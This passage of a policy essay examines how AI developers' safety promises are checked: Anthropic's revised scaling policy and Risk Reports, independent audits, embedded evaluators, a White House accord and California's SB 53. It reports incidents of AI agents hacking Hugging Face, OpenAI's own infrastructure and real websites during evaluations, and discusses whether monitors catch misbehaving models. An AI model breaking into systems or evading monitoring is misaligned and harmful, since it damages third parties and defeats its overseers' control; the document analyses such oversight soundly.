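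One of the announcement's two further reasons is that thresholds turned out to be blurry. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing such tests doesn't show that it is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models exist by the time such studies finish. The company had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, it could show governments the evidence and persuade them to act. It applied the safeguards as a precaution, but its own doubts about the risk gave others little reason to do the same.

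The other reason is that one company may be unable to provide the safeguards that later levels need. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which judged that security good enough to stop the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining the later levels so that they were easy to meet, but it declined, saying this would defeat the purpose of the policy. This is the most persuasive part of its case, because outsiders know less when a company keeps a promise by redefining its terms than when it withdraws the promise openly.

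Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year. When it came out, he wrote that he did not think today's models posed a high risk of catastrophe, and that it had been clear for some time that hopes for regulation were dashed. He thought some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work, and he was glad to be rid of them. He expected some people to be upset, because it had been easy to think Anthropic had bound itself permanently. But he pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned in it that it might drop key commitments if other developers made no similar ones.

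In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research institute that studies AI policy, also supports this approach, with reservations. It prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow in practice, and it welcomes the new goals and reports. But it notes that they still rely largely on Anthropic's own account, and it worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adopting anything in return.

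### A promise that starts to bind

The blogger thezvi was much less forgiving in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on and now has a plan rather than a set of commitments.

The timing favours the critics, because Anthropic wrote that it was restructuring the policy before reaching the higher levels, where the hardest promises would have applied. Karnofsky is right that the company could always revise its promises, but in saying so he concedes that anyone who joined Anthropic, or defended it to a legislator, because it had promised to stop was relying on a promise the company could withdraw at a single board meeting.

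The old promises did have some force. Anthropic built its filters against biological weapons to comply with its own level 3 standard, and kept to that standard even though the filters were expensive. In autumn 2026 the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised the company's record, including the loss of its commitment to slow down or stop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote a reply, which thezvi reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei wrote that the filters block enough harmless work for biologists to joke about them, and that competitors advertise their own looser ones. That Anthropic kept a fixed promise under these conditions counts against the idea that it can do as well without such promises.

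Amodei's best example for the other side is Mythos, a family of models that Anthropic had in February 2026 but did not release generally until June. In the meantime it gave access to a limited set of partners, so that they could repair their systems before many people had a model that was good at breaking into them. He thinks Anthropic probably gave up a large part of a lead of several months by waiting. Its policy did not require the wait, because it has no threshold for cyberattacks. So the company does sometimes delay a release without having promised to, even when the delay sets it back. But outsiders could not have held it to that decision, because releasing in February would have broken no commitment.

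In a later essay, *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi expects the developer to change a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to treat a plainly dangerous model as if it had crossed the threshold even when it hasn't. This would be tolerable from a company with good judgment, but people agree on rules in advance because they expect to find excuses when a launch is near. thezvi would therefore make rules much harder to loosen while a decision is pending, even if that has some drawbacks. This seems right, and it still allows companies to loosen rules. If they never could, they would write only weak ones.

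### The Roadmap

The first replacement for the old promises is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic says these are not hard commitments, but it promises to report whether it meets them and to "strive to avoid" making a goal easier merely because the company is failing to meet it. It also keeps old versions of the roadmap online.

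Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways around its filters. One of its goals from February 2026 was to develop an internal method of finding jailbreaks that found at least as much, for chemical and biological weapons, as all those outsiders combined. The company had "moderate confidence" of meeting its January 1, 2027 deadline. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed the goal on October 6, 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September.

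As written, this is a better commitment than OpenAI's pledge of compute. It has a date and a measure, and Anthropic admitted beforehand that it might fail. But Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result. Other goals are easier to meet. One was to launch "moonshot" research projects on security, which required only that the work begin. Anthropic reported by April that it had launched them and, to its credit, then replaced the goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves.

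The Roadmap is useful mainly inside the company, where a team that needs help from other departments can point to a published target. That may not be enough, since Leike's team at OpenAI could point to a public pledge and leadership still refused its requests for extra chips. If Anthropic misses a goal, the only consequence is having to admit it.

### Risk Reports and when outsiders must review them

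Anthropic also has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models the company has released, and some that it uses only internally, as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. For each main threat, the company has to describe what its models can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk is left, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. It must also list noteworthy cases in which its safeguards departed from what the previous report described, and disclose each redaction.

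These duties go further than those in the first policy, under which Anthropic published test results where it could. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. They must share the full text with at least 200 employees, some of whom would presumably notice if the public version were misleading. Until July 2026, every employee with ordinary clearance was entitled to the full text. Anthropic now promises those employees a version with minimal redactions, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some material.

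Anthropic intends to work towards regular outside review, but it is obliged to arrange one only in these cases:

- The report covers a "highly capable" model and is also "significantly redacted".
- The Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review, which may be public or private.

A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Roughly, this means that the model could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or that the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automation, and the doubling seems likely to lead to further acceleration. A report counts as significantly redacted if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether its conclusions are right. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can each make that finding.

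The first condition requires outside review only when both of its parts are met, so Anthropic could publish a heavily redacted report on a model just below the threshold without any. Anthropic also decides for itself where its models stand relative to the threshold. This makes the trust's power, added in April 2026, more important, because the trust can ask for a review regardless of the model or the redactions.

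When a review is compulsory, the rules are fairly strong. The trust must approve the reviewers, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see everything except what the law or the company's legal rights require it to withhold. They can publish anything except confidential details, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

### The report of August 2026

Anthropic's second *Risk Report* (August 2026) is 186 pages long. It assesses the risks that models might act against their makers' intentions in high-stakes settings, automate research, or help people make chemical or biological weapons. It also revealed a model, called Model 2, that the public had not known about. Anthropic described it as somewhat more capable than its best released model and planned to use it only internally.

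The most damaging disclosure, reported in Constantin's (2026) *Anthropic Risk Report* for The Next Web, was that the biological filters had been off for 11 months on some 133 million exchanges with contractors who rate the models' answers. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that the gap began in May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these filters, and that an internal setting turned off both the blocking and the record of alerts. It adds that about 50,000 contractors used the platforms, and that many of the firms that hired them had no screening that could stop even an unsophisticated bad actor.

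Anthropic had another model review the exchanges. It flagged 1,197, of which 757 came from the company's own staff and 378 were deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. People read the remaining 62 and a sample of the test transcripts. They found no clearly worrying misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had either a harmless or a harmful purpose. Anthropic still raised its rating of chemical and biological risk from very low to low but not negligible, partly because it now thought it more likely that it had missed similar problems.

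This episode is good evidence for candid reporting. About nine of the 11 months fell under the old policy, with its fixed standards. That policy allowed lighter filters for trusted users but required access controls and monitoring in return. For these contractors, the monitoring was off and the vetting was poor. So for most of a year Anthropic was apparently breaking a strict promise without knowing it. Under the new policy, it had to report what it found. Even thezvi, who had been sceptical of Risk Reports, admitted being wrong and called some of the new information alarming.

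But a company can only be candid about what it has noticed. The August report argues that monitoring would probably catch a model that was seriously misbehaving. In reply, thezvi points to an evaluation in which models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic didn't notice this until trouble at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

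The company also asked an instance of its own model, Claude Mythos 5, to check the section on misalignment, and gave it access to internal messages and code. After 24 minutes, the model concluded that the section was honest and broadly accurate, but that one passage was more reassuring than the facts supported. Publishing this criticism was a good sign, but the company's own model is not an outside reviewer.

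No outside review was compulsory when the report came out, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested one and Anthropic had not concluded that any model was past the threshold. METR reviewed two of the three main sections anyway. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it and did neither. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more private information. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed their early warning threshold in July.

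METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic allowed METR to publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Neither review covered the section on chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic had found its longest lapse. The reviews appeared in late October and early November, more than two months after the report, whereas a compulsory review would have had a target of 30 days.

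Even a voluntary review can find problems. METR agreed to review the argument in Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, that the risk from automated research was very low. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

### Promises that depend on rivals

What is left of the promise to pause is in Appendix A of the policy, which sets out three scenarios.

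| Scenario | What Anthropic promises | Does it promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong case for safety | To match or exceed those competitors in reducing risk | Yes, until it does |
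| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a clearly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Anthropic decides whether a scenario applies. It admits that it will often lack the information to be sure and will have to use its best judgment. The appendix doesn't name who makes this decision. Elsewhere in the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls about what the policy means, and that officer and the chief executive decide whether to go ahead.

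In the first scenario, Anthropic's promise to delay lasts only while it has a lead, and each month of delay lets competitors come closer. That may be sensible, since a lead is most useful if a company devotes it to safety, but it means Anthropic is promising only a limited delay, even if the danger remains when the delay ends.

Neither promise to delay covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation the collective-action argument describes and probably the most likely one. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing. The first policy required Anthropic to pause even if it was unsure what its rivals were doing, whereas now it has to pause only if it has clear or strong evidence about them. Karnofsky's escape clause from 2024 would have allowed for a reckless rival and kept the promise in force the rest of the time.

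The appendix may matter soon, because both promises to delay apply to the same highly capable models as the rules on outside review. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The policy's threshold is a doubling of the earlier rate. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought this threshold appeared to have been crossed already, thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports. Anthropic will have to state whether it agrees in its next Risk Report, which is due by mid-February 2027.

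OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own provisions for rivals with weaker safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm this rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change, remain more protective than the rival, and share information to show that it was. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that the company might adopt them only if others did. It did not specify how many others, or commit the company to telling the public if it left out a safeguard for this reason.

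Anthropic plans to maintain certain safeguards whatever its competitors do, and it has no comparable clause for lowering them. It uses competitors' conduct to decide whether it must go further. If Anthropic believes the industry is creating a high risk, and justifies continuing partly because its own share of that risk is small, its Risk Report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how much the comparison mattered. If this reasoning plays a major role, both the board and the trust must approve the report.

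OpenAI's clause is the best of the three for outsiders because it requires an announcement at the time of the change and sets a minimum that someone could check. Anthropic's explanation would be fuller but could arrive months later, and Google DeepMind promised none in its framework. All three companies let themselves judge what their rivals had done, without requiring independent confirmation.

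## The case for independent checking

Anthropic decides for itself whether its models have crossed a threshold, and OpenAI decides what counts towards its 20% of compute. People who favour independent checking want an outsider to make these judgments after seeing material the company can't publish.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest version of this argument. Miles Brundage was also a lead author of the 2020 report that called for verifiable claims, and has since left OpenAI for the research institute AVERI. The new paper has 48 authors, who don't necessarily endorse everything in it.

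### Why publication and good faith are not enough

Companies have good reasons to keep many of the decisive facts secret, even though publishing more would be the simplest remedy. A full account of how a filter fails would help people get around it, and details of training would help rivals. Companies rarely say in their publications exactly how they ran a test, whether the result holds outside it, or whether they softened or withheld bad news. Much of what they do publish also takes an expert to interpret.

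Good faith doesn't solve the problem either. Outsiders can't observe it, and a sincere company can be wrong about itself, as Anthropic was during the 11 months when its biological filters were off for contractors. Brundage and colleagues add that companies in other industries have a mixed record of checking their own work.

They therefore propose frontier AI audits, in which an independent party with deep access to non-public information verifies a developer's safety and security claims. The auditor would also compare the company's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. This comparison matters because a company can truthfully claim to be keeping a commitment that is very weak.

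An audit of this kind covers the whole company. Testers who examine only a finished model can miss a careless decision process, badly secured chips, or a model that the company uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see, among other things, training processes, records of how managers made decisions, and the allocation of compute. An auditor who could see the compute allocation could have settled within days whether OpenAI's Superalignment team was getting its 20%.

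### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion but deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues therefore grade audits by AI Assurance Level, which depends on how much the auditor sees and how much it relies on the company's word.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What it takes on trust | What it can conclude | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
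| 1 | Mainly one system, with information the company supplies | Much of what the company tells it | Whether that system has particular properties | Yes, as the best of current practice |
| 2 | More non-public information, about the company as well as its systems | Less of what the company tells it | How well the company handles its main risks | A near-term goal |
| 3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Few assumptions | Much the same as level 2, with more confidence | No |
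| 4 | Enough to catch a company that is trying to deceive it | Nothing that could hide a serious deception | That the company has not deceived it about anything important | No |

The paper defines frontier AI as systems no more than a year behind the best. It recommends level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 for the companies closest to the state of the art.

In a hypothetical case modelled on Anthropic's lapse, a company announces that its filters screen for help with biological weapons in every exchange with its best model.

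At level 1, the company gives the auditor the model with its filters on, a description of how they work, and its own test results. The auditor's specialists make 500 attempts to get dangerous help, and two succeed. The auditor can report that this version of the filters stops nearly all attempts of the kinds it tried, but it has only the company's assurance for the word "every".

At level 2, the auditor also gets a list of every route by which people reach the model, the settings on each, and interviews with the engineers who run them. By comparing server and filter counts, it finds that the servers handled 10 billion exchanges last quarter but the filters screened only 9.96 billion. The other 40 million came from a platform for contractors where somebody had switched the filters off. The auditor can now report that the claim is false and explain why.

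The auditor has still assumed that the server records are complete and genuine. At level 3 it would check more of these assumptions itself, and at level 4 it would have to rule out that the company had falsified the records or was running the model somewhere else. Nobody yet knows how to do that at an acceptable cost, so Brundage and colleagues ask governments, philanthropists and companies to fund the research. Until it succeeds, even a very good audit will detect mistakes more reliably than deliberate deception.

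A level 2 auditor could also miss the problem by not thinking to compare the counts. Anthropic's own staff had all the access they needed and still took 11 months to find it.

### When an audit expires

An audit describes a company as it was when the auditor examined it. AI developers constantly adjust their models and the software around them, and users change how they use them, so an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to expire automatically when any of those assumptions stops being true.

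In the example, the auditor might certify the filters only for the current model and filter version, and only while the company adds no new way to access the model and fewer than 0.01% of exchanges go unscreened. If the company launches a new model in March, the certificate lapses then, even if the next full audit is not until December. Without such conditions, the company could keep citing a favourable report after the system it covered had changed.

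Auditors could review slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture at intervals, look again after a major release or a serious incident, and leave fast-changing settings to automated monitoring. Of these, the monitoring is the hardest to do without. In Anthropic's case, the setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of alerts, and a certificate cannot be ended over a failed condition if nobody knows that the condition has failed.

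### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. METR soon called for independent researchers to lead inquiries into the worst incidents, or at least to review them in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wanted the researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse training data.

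OpenAI then let in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. OpenAI first invited the researchers for two days at the end of July, then asked them back twice in August, once to clear up questions and once to give them a fuller set of records. They spent six days on its premises in total. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, though almost all the records they read dated from July 7 or later. They had seven questions to answer.

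Several matters were outside the researchers' scope, including earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's infrastructure, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, thought the intrusion into OpenAI was probably more important for judging how serious the episode was, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. OpenAI's own report covered the whole two months in less depth, but the researchers did not see it before publication and had no mandate to check it.

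The investigators also could not run the internal model that was mainly responsible. A reader of the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, quotes their explanation that OpenAI said it had closed the model to its own researchers too. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant that nobody outside OpenAI could test whether the model would do the same thing again, which METR had requested.

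The three researchers had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called this analysis "very credulous" about the reasoning of the agents under review, according to a New York Times article republished in The Indian Express. Ajeya Cotra said the team's view changed substantially over the six days and that they learned some of the main concepts only on the last day. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the report would have been much worse, and readers might not have realized it.

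OpenAI could redact anything non-public except a general account of the scope and terms. It seems to have used this power sparingly, because the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the cuts they point out. The limits on scope and time weakened the inquiry more than the redactions did.

METR took no fee, its standard policy for such work, though it did use about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It also depends on companies being willing to invite outside reviewers. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from doing so again, and that this affected judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Their honest footnote is probably the best evidence available that a careful, unpaid reviewer may still not be fully independent.

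One LessWrong reader wanted neutral investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. OpenAI called the collaboration an important precedent and promised to use what it had learned to better support future inquiries. Despite the inquiry's limits, the article in The Indian Express described METR's 91-page account of the incident as the most comprehensive so far, with alarming details that had not been public before.

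### Evaluators who stay

An inquiry of this kind starts after something has gone wrong and ends when the company stops inviting outsiders in. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Amodei (2026) cited the Hugging Face incident as one of his two reasons for wanting AI companies to slow down. He proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei compared them with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. He committed Anthropic to the arrangement at once, whatever its competitors did, and Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI the same day.

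Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. Six METR employees have desks at the company, use its hardware, and have roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that the six work separately from METR colleagues who have other projects with Anthropic, and that those colleagues cannot see their work.

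Customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models are off limits to evaluators. Anthropic worries that the architecture could leak, because evaluators may also work for other companies. It says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it.

METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. These terms are much better than the ones OpenAI set in July. Even so, redactions can remove a lot, as they did from METR's October assessment of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research.

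Other evaluators have less freedom than METR. Anthropic sorts outside evaluators into three tiers, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Those in the lowest tier make narrow investigations and need permission to publish, while those in the middle tier get more information and don't need permission. METR is the only organisation in the top tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier while it reviews the August Risk Report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, which METR's reviews did not cover. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

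Anthropic's conditions for evaluators include having no stake in the company and not depending on it financially. METR, which doesn't charge for its assessments, fits these conditions. They will be harder to apply to a commercial firm like Faculty if it assesses its own client.

**OpenAI** signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. thezvi quotes the announcements at length, and the terms vary a good deal.

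| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Behaviour that OpenAI did not intend in its largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run; the two have yet to agree the scope of a second, broader assessment of monitoring |
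| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027; no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; will publish some findings |

All four are reasonable research, but thezvi observes that none covers the main job Amodei had in mind, which is to check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. They would not cover an OpenAI promise about compute, for example. thezvi also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

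Apollo's assessors can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. They may publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. This would keep rumours out of a report, but it would also keep out a warning that OpenAI preferred not to confirm and Apollo could not establish independently. Apollo can still say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

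Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read employees' conversations on OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to meet people who are not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI is right about the standards, but Altman had already set one for the company when he promised employee-like access. Mikita Balesni, who had recently left the company's safety staff, recalled that when he asked colleagues why they were negotiating with auditors over small improvements to access that Altman had already promised, nobody had a good answer.

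Anthropic's arrangement with METR looks close to level 2 on the scale of assurance levels, because the evaluators can pursue a question across the company. OpenAI's agreements are closer to level 1 because, although they allow detailed scrutiny, each covers only a particular set of models or tests that OpenAI chose.

### The White House accord

Between Amodei's proposal and these arrangements, President Trump and six technology executives signed a broader promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on September 29, 2026. It was subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Amodei signed for Anthropic, and president Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI. The other four were chief executives Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but did not sign,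 according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

The accord is one page long. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes its four "layers of controls and audits", which each company promises to put in place:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
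2. An internal team with the power to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees all this, receives the reports of the internal teams and the outside auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

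The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. According to the text, it may make sense to turn the four layers into law over time, and the companies are committed to them either way. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the agreement "morally binding". It has no legal force of its own, although the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers.

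The White House commitments of 2023 did not require an outside auditor, and the 2024 Seoul commitments let companies choose which outsiders to involve and how. The heads of the leading American developers have now endorsed the principle that an outsider should check their controls.

The accord gives the public very little evidence, though. The auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish anything, even the auditor's name. None sets a date by which a company must have an auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither establishes a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a testing method. The phrase "operating as intended" is also weaker than it sounds, because the company decides what is intended. If a company intends its filters to stop half of all dangerous requests and they do, an auditor could truthfully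 give them a pass. The part about hacking is better, because an incident like the one at Hugging Face would be strong evidence that a signatory's controls had failed, whatever the company intended.

The accord does worse on reversibility. It has no stricter rule for steps that a company cannot take back, such as publishing a model's weights. It asks companies to fix problems but does not require them to hold a model back in the meantime. It also does not require a company that drops one of the four layers to tell anyone. A company might hesitate to back out of an agreement that one of its leaders signed beside President Trump, but it could let its auditor's contract expire without much risk of drawing attention.

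The document's strongest point is named responsibility. Six people signed it personally, and it assigns defined duties to an internal team and a board committee, whereas the 2023 commitments named nobody. However, the committee is still part of the company, which does not have to tell the public who sits on it.

Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have both brought in evaluators. OpenAI's agreements plausibly count towards its commitments under the accord, since the third layer calls for an auditor or evaluator and doesn't mention employee-like access. But the four assessments cover alignment and the monitoring of models, not the biological and chemical controls listed in the first layer. OpenAI may have these covered elsewhere, because it has used outside testers for years, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. Anthropic's arrangements go beyond what the accord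 requires, but Amodei had promised them 17 days before he signed it, so the accord deserves little credit for them. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) includes both auditing and embedded evaluators among five things he wants legislation to require.

### Can the auditors be independent?

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an assessment is not truly independent if the company has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate and gives each of them different terms. (Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI.) Anthropic also chooses its evaluators. A company that chooses its evaluators may prefer agreeable ones, and evaluators who hope to be chosen again have a reason to be agreeable.

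As remedies, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships with developers and that standard terms of engagement stop companies from shopping for the least demanding auditor. People moving between a developer and an auditor, in either direction, would have to wait through a cooling-off period. The paper also calls for an urgent search for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. One possibility is for all developers to pay into a common fund and for a separate body to choose the auditor, so that no company could punish a critical report by taking its money elsewhere.

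METR's footnote suggests that changing who pays would solve only part of the problem, because its researchers took no fee and still worried about being invited back. An organisation like METR needs access more than money, and under a voluntary scheme the company controls access. To change that, someone else has to make audits a condition of something the company wants, or go further and require them by law. Brundage and colleagues suggest making audits a condition of government contracts, with the strictest requirements for uses such as health and defence. They also want governments to clarify whether insurance policies cover damage by AI, so that insurers have a reason to ask for audits too.

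There are also too few people who can do the work. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks get teams of resident examiners who can draw on decades of procedure, while six researchers with employee-level access have to read as many documents as an employee would. He would still rather have the arrangement than not, and thinks it should be judged by whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models improve.

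METR illustrates the shortage of auditors. Besides its team at Anthropic and its work for OpenAI, it published an assessment in May 2026 that drew on the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. When the same few evaluators work for several rivals, each rival has a reason to withhold its most valuable secrets, as Anthropic does with its architecture, so the shortage also reduces how much each auditor sees. Cooling-off periods would make auditors more independent but worsen the shortage for a while, since many of the people who understand these models learned how they work at the companies that build them.

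The paper proposes an accreditation programme with different grades and specialities. A firm with expertise in biosecurity could then take one part of an audit and a firm with expertise in computer security another, as subcontractors or in a consortium. The paper also recommends legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice.

Some of the people making these arguments have a stake in the result. Krell works for a security firm, as do the two other experts quoted beside him, who both welcomed Anthropic's move. All three firms would presumably gain if audits became routine. *Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three of the four organisations that OpenAI later engaged, as well as from the AI Underwriting Company and the testing firm UL Solutions. These people may still be right about companies grading themselves,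 but their stake is a reason for caution about how much auditing they recommend and who they think is qualified to do it.

The methods are also immature. METR had to use unreliable AI agents to investigate other AI agents, and it is much easier to show through testing that a model can do something than that it can't. Bad audits could be worse than none if they reassure people without cause. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could decline into a checkbox exercise. Stating an assurance level helps, because a reader of a level 1 report at least knows how much of it depends on trusting the company. Published accounts of what an auditor could not see, such as METR's in August, also help.

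Companies object that giving more outsiders access makes leaks more likely. The risk is real, but developers already let financial auditors, possible buyers and hired hackers see sensitive material under strict agreements. They could keep the most sensitive documents on their premises and let only part of the audit team read them. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI employee, argues in an article published by The Indian Express that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about intellectual property.

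Someone also has to assess the auditors. The paper's model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The AI counterpart would be a nonprofit that writes standards for auditors and can revoke their accreditation. The government would have final approval of those standards, so that companies and their auditors couldn't decide between themselves what counts as a good audit.

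## The case for legal duties and the case against them

Auditors can check a company only while it gives them access, and a company that writes its own safety policy can rewrite it. A law can take away both choices. California lets each developer write most of its own rules and then fines it for breaking them.

### How California turns a promise into a duty

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to frontier developers, which have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, whose revenue passed $500 million in the previous year.

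Suppose a large developer wants to promise that it will release no model able to help a novice build a biological weapon until its filters stop 99% of experts' attempts to get around them. Under SB 53, that promise goes through these steps:

1. The developer publishes a framework on its website, describing how it approaches ten matters. They include capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal deployment. The 99% promise goes in here.
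2. It has to "write, implement, comply with" the framework. If it releases such a model in March with filters that stop only 95% of attempts, it has broken the law as well as its word.
3. With each new model it publishes a report summarising its risk assessments, their results, how far outsiders were involved, and what else it did to follow the framework.
4. It must not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance. If the March report says the filters met the standard, that is a second violation.
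5. If it makes a material change to the framework, such as lowering 99% to 95%, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification.
6. It reports any critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.
7. For a failure at any of these steps, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. Nobody else can sue for this penalty.

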